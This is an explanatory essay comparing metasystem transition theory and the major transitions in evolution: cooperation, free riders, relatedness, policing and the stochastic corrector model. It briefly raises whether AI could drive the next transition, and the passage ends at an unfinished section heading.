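# Metasystem transitions, the major transitions in evolution, and the claim that AI is the next one

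## Where do the two theories come from, and what do they try to explain?

Life comes in nested units. Genes sit together on chromosomes, chromosomes lie inside cells, cells make up the bodies of plants and animals, and some animals, such as ants and honeybees, live in colonies whose members cannot survive for long alone. The smaller units are older than the larger ones, so several times in the history of life, units that once existed independently became parts of a larger one. Two theories try to explain these steps. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, called such a step a metasystem transition, the integration of systems under a new controlling mechanism. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used the term major transitions in evolution for rare changes that brought new units of reproduction, new ways of passing on information, or both. Some later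 authors hold that artificial intelligence (AI), or the merging of people with it, will be the next such step.

Francis Heylighen's *Evolutionary Transitions* (2000), a joint review of five books on the subject, explains the order of the steps by noting that a composite system can form only after its components exist. Why the larger units hold together is harder to explain, because natural selection continues to act on the parts after they join. A cell in an animal's body that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendant cells, and if they inherit the faster division, the result may be a tumour, which grows for a while and then kills the animal. Similarly, a worker bee that lays her own eggs while her sisters feed the brood may leave more offspring but harm the colony. Bodies and bee colonies are common even though selection among their parts should tend to break them up.

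### Natural selection and its levels

Natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must vary, the variation must be heritable (offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large), and some variants must leave more offspring than others. When all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, without anyone intending it. If some deer run faster only because they ate better when young, the next generation will be no faster even if wolves kill the slow ones, because the difference in speed isn't heritable.

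Genes, cells, animals and whole colonies can all vary, pass on their traits and leave more or fewer copies, and each kind of unit that does so is a level of selection. Turchin makes this point in passing in *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the opening chapter of his main book. He says the varying copies may compete as separate living beings, or they may be elements of a more complex form, in which case selection also acts on the structure of that form.

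Selection can act in opposite directions at two levels at once. In the following invented example, the outcome depends on how much two colonies of 100 cells differ in their share of cooperators. Cooperators make a substance that helps every cell in their colony divide, while free riders use it but make none. Each free rider leaves 1 descendant plus twice the fraction of cooperators in its colony, and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because making the substance takes resources. If the first colony starts with 80 cooperators and the second with 20, free riders leave 2.6 descendants each and cooperators 2.4 in the first colony, compared with 1.4 and 1.2 in the second. The cooperators' share falls within both colonies, from 80 to 79 per cent and from 20 to 18 per cent. Across the two colonies together, it rises from 50 to 57 per cent because the first colony grows to 244 cells and the second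 only to 136. If both colonies instead start with 50 cooperators, they grow equally, so there is no selection between them and the cooperators' overall share falls to 47 per cent.

So the outcome depends on how much of the variation lies between the colonies and how much lies within them. Even in the favourable case, the gain does not last if the same two colonies just keep growing, because free riders keep spreading within each. For it to last, new colonies that differ from one another have to keep forming, for instance by each starting from a single cell.

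Organisms have mechanisms that limit the variation inside them. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and in humans they pass to the offspring only through the mother. Heylighen reports that the egg destroys the few that enter with the sperm. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argue that this prevents a contest between two strains, in which the strain best at copying itself might win and harm the cell. On Heylighen's account, the difficult stage comes before such mechanisms exist, when the parts already give something up for the whole but can still reproduce without it, and free riders do best.

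### Systems and control

Turchin came to nested systems from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener described as the theory of relationships and control in the living organism and the machine. Its basic vocabulary is small. A system is an object that consists of other objects, its subsystems. Almost anything fits that description, so for Turchin the word has content only as one half of the pair, system and subsystem. A state is the condition a system is in at a given moment. If a system has m subsystems that can vary independently, with n₁, n₂, … nₘ possible states, then the whole has

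N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ

possible states, and Turchin measures the information needed to put it into one particular state as log N. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 joint states, and with logarithms to base 2 it takes 10 bits to fix one of them.

In Turchin's chapter, control is the organization of a system in time for a purpose. The standard simple example is a thermostat, which has a goal (the set temperature), a sensor (the thermometer) and a means of correction (the heater's switch). When the room is too cold, the switch closes and the room warms until the thermometer registers the change and the switch opens again. This loop from action back to measurement is called feedback. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) gives an animal example, a hypothetical creature that "loves" water at 16 degrees Celsius. The firing rate of its neurons represents that temperature, and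 the creature moves until the surrounding water matches it.

Many writers use "control" more loosely, for any restriction that one system or level places on another's behavior. A fence controls sheep only in this loose sense, because it doesn't measure or correct anything. The difference matters for claims that a body controls its cells or that a society controls its members.

Cyberneticists ignore what a system is made of. Turchin treats two physically different objects as identical at that level of description if their subsystems are connected in the same way, and he says a radar circuit, a computer program and the human nervous system can all be analyzed the same way. A theory about cells and animals can therefore have consequences for machines.

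The cyberneticists' idea of selection is broad in the same way. Heylighen and Turchin (1996), in *The trial-and-error method*, hold that any variation, blind or guided, results in evolution if the unfit trials disappear and the fit ones persist or multiply. Because persistence is enough, a stable molecule or a durable institution can be a product of selection in this sense without having offspring, whereas the biologists' three conditions require reproduction. A computer program that people keep using easily meets the cyberneticists' criterion, but to meet the biologists' conditions it would have to leave copies that vary, inherit the variations, and differ in how many further copies they leave.

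### Turchin and the Principia Cybernetica Project

Turchin, born in 1931, took a degree in theoretical physics in 1952 and worked on neutrons and solids at Obninsk, a Soviet research town near Moscow. In 1964 he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where he designed Refal, a programming language that Soviet computer scientists used widely. He also became a dissident. In 1968 he signed letters protesting the crackdown on government critics and wrote *The Inertia of Fear*, an attack on what remained of Stalinism. It circulated in samizdat, the underground copying of manuscripts. He defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973 and lost his post the next year. In 1977 the authorities forced him out of the country. He then taught computer science at City College in New York, and died in 2010.

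*The Phenomenon of Science*, the book that introduced the metasystem transition, came out in English in 1977, but Turchin had written it years earlier. Sources differ on when. In the foreword, the historian Loren Graham says Turchin wrote it before his political difficulties, which Graham dates from 1968. Two pages on the website of the Principia Cybernetica Project, which Turchin later helped to found, give other dates. *"The Phenomenon of Science", a book on MSTT* (metasystem transition theory) says the book first took shape during the 1960s, while *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* gives 1970. Turchin most likely drafted it in the 1960s and had a complete manuscript by about 1970. Graham's remark fits this if he was thinking mainly of Turchin's demotion and dismissal in 1973 and 1974. A leading Soviet publisher accepted the manuscript, then dropped it because of Turchin's politics,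 not its contents.

Heylighen notes that Turchin's book, written before the great debates over sociobiology (the evolutionary study of social behaviour), skips the question of how cooperation can evolve. Because of this early date, Turchin writes a good deal about how levels accumulate but very little about why free riders do not make them collapse.

Turchin started from the study of science rather than biology. In the preface to *The Phenomenon of Science*, he asks what scientific knowledge is and explains that he first used the metasystem transition to analyse the languages and notations of science. He later found that he could describe the evolution of life in the same terms, from the first cells to modern theories and industrial production. He expected specialists to find mistakes in such a broad account. In an admiring review, *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, Joslyn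 (1986) criticises Turchin for writing about nature as though it had tasks to perform, which is awkward in a theory meant to derive purposeful behaviour from blind trial and error. Joslyn also notes that Turchin makes little use of information theory and never mentions entropy.

The reviewer, Cliff Joslyn, was a student of Turchin's, and the two founded the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989. Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, joined them in 1990. The name alludes to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to set mathematics on a single logical foundation. Heylighen (2000), in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View*, describes the project as an attempt to do something similar for cybernetics, using cybernetic methods. The project's website opened in 1993 and held about 2,000 linked documents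 by 2000. The project aimed to cover much more than evolution. Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transition Theory* uses that name for a whole philosophy, which includes a theory of knowledge, an ethics and predictions about the future of humanity.

### Maynard Smith and Szathmáry

Maynard Smith was a British evolutionary biologist, best known for applying game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to animal behaviour. Szathmáry, a Hungarian, worked on molecular biology and the origin of life. In 1995 they published *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and a short statement of its argument in *Nature*. They followed these in 1999 with a more accessible book, *The Origins of Life*.

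Maynard Smith and Szathmáry disagree with Turchin about what needs explaining. Like them, Turchin does not believe that evolution has a goal, but he describes a general pattern of growing complexity. His first chapter opens by asserting that, as far as anyone knows, living matter has always been increasing in mass and becoming more complex in its organization. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no evidence that they generally do. Some lineages have, since animals and plants are more complex than single-celled organisms with nuclei, which are more complex than bacteria. They suggest that a short series of transitions may account for this, and they try to explain those few unusual events.

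They also accept a stricter standard of explanation. As Heylighen describes it, each transition has to come about through small, undirected variations, each of which leaves its bearer fit enough to survive. They therefore have to deal with free riders at every step. They look case by case for what may have suppressed defection, and offer no general solution. Often they have to guess. For example, they can say what purpose the destruction of the father's mitochondria serves, but not how the egg came to destroy them. Heylighen thinks this is as much as anyone could expect, given how little biologists know about the history of such mechanisms.

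### Two literatures in one year

Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin edited the main collection of papers on metasystem transitions, a special issue of the journal *World Futures* that also dates from 1995. Principia Cybernetica's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"* lists the contents and says that the contributors had reached no consensus on many of the topics. Heylighen's paper defines the metasystem transition somewhat differently from Turchin's. Another paper, by Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell, discusses cooperation and competition among selfish individuals, a subject Turchin had left out, and applies it to human society.

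Five years later Heylighen observed that writers on evolutionary levels worked mostly in isolation and that their works "hardly make reference to each other". He attributed this to the subject, which draws on physics, chemistry, biology and sociology but belongs to none of them. His own project is the exception. *Biological Evolution*, a web page by Joslyn and Heylighen (1992, revised August 1995), lists the origins of life, the complex cell, multicellular organisms and sex as metasystem transitions, and refers readers to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's then new book for a detailed treatment of all four. Joslyn and Heylighen evidently took the biologists' cases to be instances of their own concept, but they give no argument for this. It is not obvious, because a new level of control might appear without a new unit of reproduction, or the reverse.

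Turchin expected the next large metasystem transition to produce a "super-being" that would take in the whole of humanity, and other writers have since given AI a leading part in the next step. A machine system might come to direct much of what people do without changing human reproduction or inheritance. That could meet Turchin's criterion for a transition but not the biologists'.

Parts that join a larger unit can also lose abilities they had on their own. Genes on a chromosome can no longer replicate separately, and most cells in an animal's body will never produce a new animal. Turchin warned that comparing society with an organism was dangerous because, in vulgar form, it could lead to the idea of a "fascist-type totalitarian state", though he denied that this counted against the truth of the theory. If people did become parts of some larger unit, they might lose the ability to reproduce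 outside it, to do many of the things they can do now, or to set their own goals, and they could lose one of these abilities without losing the others.

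## What is a metasystem transition?

*The Metasystem Transition*, a Principia Cybernetica web page that Turchin and Joslyn wrote in 1993 and later revised, starts its definition with a system S of any kind. Some process makes copies of S, which need not be identical. The copies then become parts of a new system, S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls both what the copies do and how new ones come into being. S′ is a metasystem with respect to S, and its formation is the metasystem transition. Since S can be any system, S′ can later take the place of S in another transition, and a series of transitions creates several levels of control.

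The controlling mechanism distinguishes a metasystem from a gathering of similar units. Strangers crossing a railway station are only a gathering, because nothing in the crowd controls where each of them walks.

In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the third chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin had started from a subsystem rather than a whole system. He describes an animal as having one subsystem that appeared more recently than the others and controls them. This subsystem multiplies, and through trial and error the copies come together under a new subsystem, which becomes the highest controller. A nervous system can therefore go through a metasystem transition while the animal remains a single animal.

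### Cells in a body

The standard example is the origin of multicellular organisms. Here S is a living cell that can survive on its own, and S′ is an organism of thousands or millions of cells. According to Principia Cybernetica, control is rudimentary at first. The ordinary laws of nature hold the cells together, and no separate part of the organism controls them. Through further metasystem transitions, the cells specialise and form tissues, the tissues form organs, and finally hormones and nerves regulate the whole body.

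The earliest stage barely fits the definition. Sticking together controls cells only in the loose sense that a fence controls sheep, and it does not regulate the production of new cells. If this loose control is enough, the transition happens as soon as cells form a lasting clump. Under a stricter definition that requires something like hormones or nerves, the clump is still just a collection of cells, and the transition happens much later. Turchin and Joslyn take the first view. Heylighen, summarising Turchin, instead describes the later stage, in which a metasystem makes different cells perform different functions at different moments.

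### Control of an activity

Often nobody knows a system's structure well enough to say which parts are the copies and where the controller is. Turchin therefore describes the same kind of event a second time, in terms of what the system does. Let A be the activity at the top level of control. If a new activity A′ appears that controls A, a metasystem transition has taken place:

control of A = A′

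Turchin needed a formula like this because he wanted to trace the evolution of the brain, whose workings he could describe only from the outside. His main sequence runs from the first organs of motion to human society. In each step, the second activity controls the first:

- position → movement: structures such as cilia and flagella move parts of the cell whose positions had been random
- movement → irritability, or the simple reflex: an outside stimulus triggers the movement
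- irritability → complex reflex: a nerve net comes between stimulus and response, so that the response also depends on the animal's goal
- reflexes → associating: the animal learns new connections
- associating → human thinking: people form associations arbitrarily, without waiting for experience to supply them
- human thinking → culture: a shared culture steers how people form new ways of thinking

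One example is the step from reflexes to associating. An animal that has only complex reflexes inherits a nerve net whose connections stay the same for life, so it cannot learn from experience, however elaborate the net is. Learning requires connections that can change, and Turchin counts the components that change them as controlling the reflexes. He illustrates this with the conditioned reflex, which the physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied. Food makes an animal salivate without training. If a whistle always accompanies the food, the animal comes to treat the two as one situation, and eventually the whistle alone makes it salivate. The inborn reflex from food to salivation remains, but the animal's own history now determines what else triggers salivation.

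Turchin also explains why this ability is useful. Inherited connections can reflect regularities that hold at all times and in every habitat, but a more local regularity, such as a particular whistle before a meal, requires connections that form within one lifetime.

The advantage of the formula is that an observer can apply it without knowing which neurons are involved. Turchin says his diagram of the conditioned reflex contains no hypothesis about the nerve net and only describes observed facts: food leads to salivation, the whistle comes to do so as well, and the two processes must therefore merge at some point. To identify a transition, an observer only has to show that an activity that used to be fixed now varies under the influence of a new one.

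However, the formula and the original definition do not always identify the same events. Turchin accepted that the origin of multicellular organisms turned a system into a metasystem, but he wrote that it was "not describable in functional terms". Single cells can already respond to stimuli, and joining them only allows that ability to develop fully. His main sequence therefore omits multicellularity, the standard example of a metasystem transition.

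The formula also depends on a loose sense of control. The first controlling activity on the list is movement, which Turchin says bears no relation at this stage to the state of the environment, so it involves no goal or sensor. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) contrasts Turchin's view with that of William Powers, the originator of perceptual control theory. Powers accepted only the strict sense of control, in which a system has a goal and a sensor, as a thermostat does. He concluded that societies contain no control systems above the individual, only people who try to influence one another. By his standard, neither the first step on Turchin's list nor the last would be a metasystem transition.

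### Armies, computers and tools

When multicellular organisms or human societies form, the units that join are whole organisms. In other cases the transition takes place inside a larger system, which continues to exist around it. A state that drafts an army puts conscripts under a hierarchy of command, but the units it brings together are individual people and not whole societies. Principia Cybernetica uses two terms to describe such differences. The scope of a transition is the original system S, and its scale is the number of systems that join. For an army of 10,000, the scope is one conscript and the scale is 10,000. (In 1977 Turchin had used "scale" more loosely, for how large a system the transition affected.)

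A transition affects the whole system more when it happens at a higher level. In *From Step to Step*, the fifth chapter of his book, Turchin imagines a system with subsystems nested several levels deep. A transition at the lowest level may greatly improve the subsystem just above it, but it improves the next one up less, and the whole system least. His sequence for animals follows the highest level of control, where a change affects the organism most.

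The history of computing provides an example without any living parts. In a mechanical calculator, the highest activity is performing the four operations of arithmetic. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed storing programs in the same way as data. A computer built on this principle still does arithmetic, but a program controls which operations it performs, so it has two levels of control instead of one. Machine-independent programming languages, beginning with Fortran, added a third level, in which a translator turns what the user has written into the program that controls the hardware. Turchin and Joslyn leave the user out of this count because a human being is always at the top with any instrument.

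Building a stored-program computer doesn't require joining many calculators together. The definition allows for such cases because the minimum scale is one. At that scale there are no copies of S, but a new level of control still appears over the single original, and Turchin and Joslyn count this as a metasystem transition. This is odd for a definition that begins with making copies, because a single unit leaves nothing to integrate. The new controller is the only part of the definition that every case must satisfy.

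Turchin applies the idea even more widely in his account of technology. He says that a tool and the objects it works on form a metasystem, because the tool acts on the objects. People can then make a second tool to improve the first, a third to improve the second, and so on. He compares this to a child on a giant staircase who one day grows tall enough to climb the first step, and can then climb all the others. His other examples include farming, through which people gained control over plants and animals they had previously only gathered and hunted, and the stone-pointed spear, whose maker, he says, creates one system out of two subsystems. Farming fits the definition fairly well, but the spear does not, because neither the point nor the shaft controls the other and no third part controls both.

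Examples like the spear make the theory hard to test. Turchin assumes that any qualitative change in a system results from a metasystem transition at some level of its structure, and he calls the transition the "universal quantum of development". If every qualitative change is evidence of a transition somewhere inside the system, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

The claim that metasystem transitions provide an objective, quantitative measure of evolutionary progress has a similar problem. The measure requires counting levels, and the count depends on what one accepts as a level. Heylighen raises this objection against Max Pettersson, who looked for numerical laws relating nine levels of organization. Heylighen points out that one could divide a nation into regions, counties, cities, neighbourhoods and households, each of which would meet Pettersson's criteria for a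 level. Pettersson's numerical relations would then no longer hold.

### Growth and specialisation

Turchin argues that the controller begins to form while there are still few units, although the definition may suggest that copies accumulate first. His reason is that trial and error cannot search through the possible combinations of many units. Five different units, for example, can stand in a row in 120 different orders, but twenty can do so in more than two billion billion. Once a controller exists, additional units become useful to the organism, and their number rises steeply. Turchin calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, which is the level of the units directly below the new controller.

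Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* describes this as a positive feedback. When the units become more numerous and varied, a better controller is worth having, and a better controller makes more units worth having. Change therefore speeds up after a transition and slows down as the system approaches a new equilibrium. For instance, after sequences of four nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) came to encode proteins, the sequences grew to many thousands of nucleotides. Multicellular organisms and well-organized human societies also grew after they first appeared. The examples fit the law, but Turchin and his colleagues do not specify how fast growth should be or where it should stop, so a lineage that stayed small for a long time would not clearly refute it.

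The law also makes transitions hard to date from behaviour alone. Turchin says a transition shows in an organism's behaviour only some time after the new level has formed, once the units below it have multiplied.

The units also specialize. A cell that lives alone has to do everything it needs to survive, but in a body other cells perform many of these functions, so it no longer has to perform them itself. Turchin says that after integration, subsystems adapt to one activity and lose their capability for others, as muscle and nerve cells have done. He presents this as a general feature of metasystem transitions and does not discuss in that passage what it means for the parts' freedom.

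Often the controller consists of modified units. Turchin (1991), in *Integration and differentiation*, notes that nerve cells are basically the same kind of thing as the single-celled organisms that have existed since early in evolution. Similarly, army officers are "specialized soldiers", human beings like those they command but with different training and functions. So the additional mechanism in the definition does not have to come from outside, because some of the units may come to control the rest.

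### Copies and partners

In Turchin's account, the units start out alike. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, summarises this account as duplication of the original system followed by control over the copies, which excludes a transition with a scale of one. Sharov calls this type homogeneous and adds a heterogeneous type, symbiosis, in which dissimilar organisms join. The example in Principia Cybernetica's *Symbiosis as a Metasystem Transition* is the lichen, which consists of algae and fungi. Heylighen and Campbell explain that both partners gain, since the alga makes organic matter from carbon dioxide in the air and the fungus turns organic matter into other resources that the alga cannot produce. Because the partners already differ when they join, they do not have to specialise afterwards, although both may change considerably as they evolve together.

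Including symbiosis stretches Turchin's concept. A lichen begins with an alga and a fungus, not copies of a single system S, and it is not obvious what controls the two. Sharov describes their relationship as cooperation, which is not part of Turchin's definition.

As Heylighen noted, Turchin does not explain how cooperation survives free riders. Turchin and others argue that a coordinated system will be fitter than an uncoordinated collection of the same parts. Heylighen and Campbell agree, but they add that competition between the parts can keep such a system from forming. This competition is especially strong when the parts are similar, because they need the same resources. In a forest, for example, each tree has to grow taller to avoid being shaded by its neighbours. On average the trees get no more light than before, but they need more water and nutrients and are more likely to blow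 down. Homogeneous transitions, which are Turchin's standard case, start with similar units, so the gap in his theory affects them more than it affects lichens, which combine different kinds of organisms.

Sharov (1998) offers a partial answer for homogeneous transitions. If animals lay their eggs in clusters and the young do not move far, most of an individual's neighbours will be relatives. An individual that helps its neighbours will then mostly help others that share its tendency to help, so cooperation can spread. Biologists call this kin selection, and it can work before a controller exists.

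## What is a major transition in evolution?

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry started from a list of events and asked what the events had in common. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, number the eight transitions of the 1995 book as follows:

1. Replicating molecules → populations of molecules inside compartments (protocells)
2. Independent genes → chromosomes
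3. RNA as both gene and enzyme → DNA as the gene and proteins as the enzymes, which requires a genetic code
4. Prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) → eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus)
5. Asexual clones → sexual populations
6. Single-celled eukaryotes → multicellular organisms with differentiated cells
7. Solitary individuals → colonies with castes that do not reproduce
8. Primate societies → human societies with language

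Two features recur in these transitions. The first, seen in most of them, is that units that once replicated on their own can now replicate only as part of a larger whole. For instance, a cell copies a gene on a chromosome only when it copies the chromosome. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry considered this loss of independent replication the most important feature. The second is a change in how living things store information and pass it on.

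New inheritance systems tend to start with little variety. Jablonka and Lamb describe the chemoton, a theoretical protocell devised by the chemist Tibor Gánti, which contains a chain molecule made of one kind of unit. Such chains can differ only in length, so they allow few heritable variants. With two kinds of unit, the order matters too, and a chain of ten units can take 1,024 forms. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls heredity unlimited once the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that have ever lived. He counts both genes and language as unlimited, which helps explain why language is on a list of transitions that mostly involve molecules and cells.

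The two features do not always occur together. The genetic code and language each gave an existing kind of individual a new kind of information to use and transmit, but, as Jablonka and Lamb point out, neither made a larger individual out of smaller ones. Sex is also an exception, because although it produced sexual populations and species, a species is not an integrated whole that reproduces as a unit.

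### Relatedness

When a larger unit forms, free riders can gain by replicating at its expense. This problem probably goes back to the first genes. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that inaccurate copying limits how much information natural selection can maintain in one molecule, because long molecules pick up errors too quickly. Early life would therefore have needed several short genes, which would have competed with one another. As a solution, Eigen proposed the hypercycle, a set of molecules in which each helps another replicate. However, Szathmáry explains that a parasitic molecule can destroy a hypercycle if it receives help, gives none and replicates faster than the rest.

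*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions for cooperation to evolve despite free riders. Cooperation must bring a practical benefit, such as protection from predators, and enough of that benefit must go to the cooperators or their relatives.

Relatives matter because they carry many of the same genes. Biologists measure this by relatedness, which is roughly the share of genes two individuals have in common through recent descent. In most animals, a parent passes half its genes to each offspring, so its relatedness to them is 1/2. Relatedness between full siblings is also 1/2 on average, and between half-siblings, who share only one parent, it is 1/4.

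Suppose that a young animal gives up m offspring of its own and helps its parents to raise n extra siblings instead. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping if

n × relatedness to siblings > m × 1/2

If the helper gives up two offspring, the right-hand side is 1. Full siblings contribute 1/2 each, so it takes more than two to make up for the loss. Half-siblings contribute 1/4 each, so it takes more than four.

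Suppose the helper can raise three extra siblings in place of two offspring. The family then produces more young if it helps, whether the siblings are full or half. Three full siblings count for 1.5, so selection favours helping. Three half-siblings count for only 0.75, so selection favours breeding alone, even though the family ends up with fewer young. A bigger benefit would make half-siblings worth helping too, but the conflict would return if the benefit fell again.

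West and colleagues explain that one way to remove this conflict is for a helper to be as closely related to the siblings it could raise as to its own offspring. The helper then gains most by doing whatever produces the most young. This is true of families in which the mother mates with one male for life, and of clones, where relatedness is 1 in both cases.

The known cases fit this well. Organisms that can live only as multicellular bodies have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, so that the whole body is a clone. Slime mould cells, which gather from separate places, can still live alone. Animal colonies with castes of helpers have evolved only where offspring stayed with a mother who mated with one male or reproduced asexually. Queens in some of these species now mate with several males, but began doing so after the castes were established. This evidence comes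 from comparing living lineages rather than from experiments, and West and colleagues call many of their ideas tentative.

### Shared reproductive fate and policing

Partnerships between species depend on whether one partner can reproduce without the other, since relatedness cannot explain why different species stay together. *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids and pass from mother to offspring, so a strain can reach more aphids only if its host has more young. If bacteria can also spread directly between hosts, a strain may gain by exploiting its current host and moving on. West and colleagues report that, in a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasitism to cooperation went together with the loss of direct spread between hosts. Relatedness still matters among the bacteria inside one host, because without it one strain could live off the work of the others.

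Members of a group can also stop one another from cheating, which biologists call policing. Policing that suppressed all cheating would be another way to remove the conflict within a group. Squid that use luminous bacteria for camouflage eliminate any bacteria that produce no light. In honeybees, workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. Female bees have two sets of chromosomes and males only one, so a worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2 but to her brother only 1/4, and she stands to gain by laying eggs. But when the queen has mated with many males, a typical worker's relatedness to another worker's son is only about 1/8, so each worker does better if the others raise the queen's sons instead of their own.

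Cells contain comparable mechanisms. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) mentions the control of transposons, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome, and the control of genes that distort the formation of eggs and sperm in ways that increase their own transmission.

Biologists disagree about how much such mechanisms contributed to the transitions. West and colleagues think they played a limited role within species, because bodies evolved from clones and insect colonies from monogamous families, where there was little or no competition to suppress. They also note that additional policing often brings diminishing benefits, so selection may favour only partial control. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma goes further and argues that conflict played almost no part in the origin of these transitions.

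Bourke agrees with Boomsma about multicellular bodies but, with good reason, not about colonies. Cells in a clone have a relatedness of 1 to each other, so they have no conflicts of interest, at least until mutations build up. In a monogamous family, equal relatedness removes only the conflict over whether to raise siblings or offspring. Other conflicts remain, such as which daughter replaces the founding queen. In a species where both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, a daughter has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own offspring but only 1/4 to her sister's, so each daughter would gain by being the replacement. West and colleagues describe a similar contest in *Melipona* bees, where a wasteful 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens.

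Bourke adds that the cells of the first multicellular bodies could cooperate without conflict partly because each cell already had mechanisms for controlling selfish genes.

### The stochastic corrector model

The earliest genes had none of these mechanisms. In the 1980s Szathmáry and a colleague developed the stochastic corrector model to show how natural selection between small groups of genes could keep a necessary gene that replicates slowly from disappearing. Each group is a protocell with a few copies of several genes that its metabolism needs. Inside a protocell, the genes that replicate fastest become more common. But protocells with a balanced mixture of genes grow and divide faster. When a protocell divides, its genes go to the two daughters at random.

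Random division makes the correction possible. In an invented example, a protocell works best with equal numbers of genes A and B, but B replicates faster. When the protocell divides, it has two copies of A and four of B, and each daughter receives three of the six. Three times in five, each daughter gets one A and two Bs, the same proportions as the parent. Two times in five, one daughter gets both copies of A and a single B, while the other gets only Bs and dies. Chance has raised the share of A from one third to two thirds in the surviving daughter, and the faster replication of B then brings the mixture back towards balance.

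This works only if the groups are small. If the protocell had 200 copies of A and 400 of B, nearly every daughter would have about one third A, so there would be little variation between protocells for selection to act on. According to Szathmáry, there must also be many more protocells than genes in each one, no genes may move between protocells, and each protocell must have a single parent.

In the stochastic corrector model, each protocell is a group of molecules that reproduces as a unit. Biologists therefore count how many daughter protocells each protocell leaves, as well as how many copies each molecule leaves. Szathmáry contrasts this with looser arrangements, such as molecules on a mineral surface that mostly interact with their neighbours. There, biologists count only the copies each molecule leaves, and its neighbours affect that number.

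The random division leaves some daughters without an essential gene, and they die. A chromosome makes these deaths less common by keeping the genes together. It also makes the genes replicate at the same time, so none can outpace the rest. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used the model to show that linked genes can spread even though a longer molecule takes longer to copy.

### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

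The stochastic corrector model applies to different genes that need one another, while Hamilton's rule applies to relatives. In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, Queller uses this difference to classify transitions, as he first proposed in a 1997 review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book. He distinguishes fraternal transitions, which join similar units, such as the cells of one body, from egalitarian transitions, which join different units, such as genes on a chromosome, or the nucleus of a cell and its organelles (the specialised structures around it).

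When similar units join together, they at first gain mainly from size. For example, a clump of cells may be too big for a predator to swallow, even though all its cells do the same work. Specialisation comes later, so it cannot explain why the cells first stayed together. The partners in an egalitarian transition already differ, so they gain from the division of labour as soon as they join.

In a fraternal group, most members can stop reproducing altogether because others pass on the same genes, and kinship limits conflict among them. In an egalitarian group, every partner has to keep reproducing because, as Szathmáry notes of lichens, the fungus cannot produce an alga. A partner may still lose the ability to reproduce alone. Queller names mutual dependence as the main control on conflict in egalitarian groups, and Szathmáry names fairness in reproduction, as when all the genes on a chromosome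 replicate once per division.

### The 2015 revision

Szathmáry revised the theory in 2015. He kept its two dimensions, individuality and information, and added Queller's two types. He also adopted Bourke's division of each transition into three phases: formation, when the units come together; maintenance, when something keeps the group from breaking up; and transformation, when the group evolves further as a unit. In multicellular bodies, cells first gained from being part of a larger group. The body then evolved control over cell division, and some lineages later began setting aside a germ line (the cells that produce eggs and sperm) early in development.

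The revised table has seven transitions:

| Transition | Larger unit | Change in inheritance | Compared with 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocells | Compartments containing cooperating genes | Cells enclose genetic information | Now includes chromosomes |
| Genetic code and prokaryotic cells | Merged networks of molecules | A code relates genes to proteins | Kept, with a new explanation |
| Eukaryotic cells | Host cell with the ancestors of mitochondria | Genomes in different compartments work together | Now includes sex |
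| Plastids | Eukaryotic cell with photosynthetic bacteria | Genomes in different compartments work together | Added |
| Multicellular plants, animals and fungi | Bodies with specialised cells | Cells pass on states of gene activity | Kept |
| Animal societies with non-reproductive castes | Colonies | Signalling and social learning | Kept |
| Societies with natural language | Large cooperating groups of non-relatives | Language with complex syntax | Kept |

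The phases account for both removals. Chromosomes formed inside protocells and ended most of the competition between their genes, so Szathmáry treats them as the transformation phase of the transition to protocells. He makes sex part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell because the two seem to have evolved at about the same time. He also argues that a mating pair, unlike the other larger units on the list, does not reproduce as a unit, since its offspring are individuals and not new pairs. He leaves open whether sex will stay off the list, because biologists still lack a detailed account of how the eukaryotic cell arose.

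Plastids are the structures in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Like mitochondria, they descend from free-living bacteria, but those bacteria entered a eukaryotic cell that was already established, and several eukaryotic lineages seem never to have had plastids. Szathmáry therefore counts their origin as a separate transition. The process also repeated at a higher level, when eukaryotic cells took in other eukaryotic cells that contained plastids.

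Szathmáry also introduced a category of limited transitions, which resemble the major ones but did not lead to a vast range of new species. Examples include lichens and *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. *Paulinella* differs from the plastids in the main table mainly in the number and variety of descendants. Szathmáry accepts that a transition can be classed as major or limited only in hindsight. Herron objects to using importance as a criterion because it depends on what happens after a transition and cannot be judged for recent ones. He would include every case in which a new kind of evolving individual appears, however few descendants it has.

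### Does the list have any unity?

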